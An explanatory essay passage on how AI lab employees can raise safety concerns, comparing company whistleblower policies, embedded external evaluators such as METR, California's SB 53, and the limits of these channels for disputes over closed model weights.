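OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It lets staff report to managers, the legal team or an anonymous line, promises no retaliation, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic promised in its 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* that employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The second promise largely meets the Right to Warn letter's first request. Some of Anthropic's earlier severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses.

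A company writes these policies and decides whether someone has broken them. OpenAI can follow the wording of a promise never to punish people for raising concerns and still dismiss someone for how they handled the information behind a concern. The distinction is legitimate, since raising a concern does not entitle anyone to disclose company secrets. But employees can't rely on it unless they know in advance which outsiders they may talk to and what they may say. The three researchers asked OpenAI to make this clear.

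For an employee whose warning needs no confidential evidence, resigning and speaking publicly is simpler than leaking. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the city council asked him to testify as the council considered a set of AI bills. A former employee can argue about the industry's direction without documents, but usually needs one to prove that a company hid a particular test result.

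### Assessors inside the labs

The Right to Warn signatories had asked for an independent expert organisation that employees could turn to. Two years later, labs began to let such organisations in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September to expand access for outside evaluators too. The dismissed researchers feared that their firing would become an excuse to back out, but OpenAI went ahead, and that November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

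Suppose an engineer knows that a model failed a safety test and that the company has not disclosed it. To convince a journalist, the engineer would have to copy the results. An embedded assessor may already have access to them, so the engineer only needs to say where to look. The assessor can then check the claim, ask the company for its side and publish a finding without any confidential document leaving the company. The engineer is also harder to identify, because the assessor could have found the results without help.

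This works only if employees may speak to the assessors freely. Korbak had explicit permission to talk to METR, but says he lost his job over how he did it. An agreement that lets METR read company records does not by itself allow an engineer to tell METR which ones to read. Written permission to raise any safety concern with an assessor in confidence would remove much of the doubt.

The companies also limit what assessors can do. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Redaction is reasonable when it removes a description of how to steal weights or build a weapon, but more worrying when it removes the detail that shows how serious a problem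 was. A delayed report may also come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

Comparing METR to a bank examiner somewhat overstates its power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes and impose penalties, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR's power at the labs depends on agreements with the companies it assesses, and consists mainly of being able to publish its findings. That is still more than the Defense Department's inspector general gave Thomas Drake, whose complaint was largely vindicated but stayed out of public view for years.

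### Hidden risk and closed weights

SB 53 works fairly well for an employee who wants a dangerous test stopped, provided the danger is large enough, because it provides an internal process and protects reports to the attorney general. An embedded assessor comes closest to meeting the needs of an employee who thinks the public has a right to know, because the assessor can publish what it finds. As an outsider the company has already approved, the assessor could also attract people who would never call a company hotline, like the half of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker who went outside the company first.

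These channels don't help an employee who objects to the lab keeping its model weights closed. A lab can obey SB 53, publish every test result, cooperate with METR and treat its staff well while keeping the weights of its best model private. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to make a lab publish them. If an assessor confirmed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, that would strengthen the case for withholding the weights, and a report of weak security would normally lead the company to guard them more tightly.

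The two objections overlap in one situation, where a lab tells the public that a model is too dangerous to release and an employee knows that the lab's own tests found no such danger. The employee could report this to an assessor, because the company would be misleading people about risk. If the assessor published the results, that would expose the false excuse, but the company could drop the safety argument and keep the weights closed for profit. Anyone who thought that no company should own such a model would be as dissatisfied as before.
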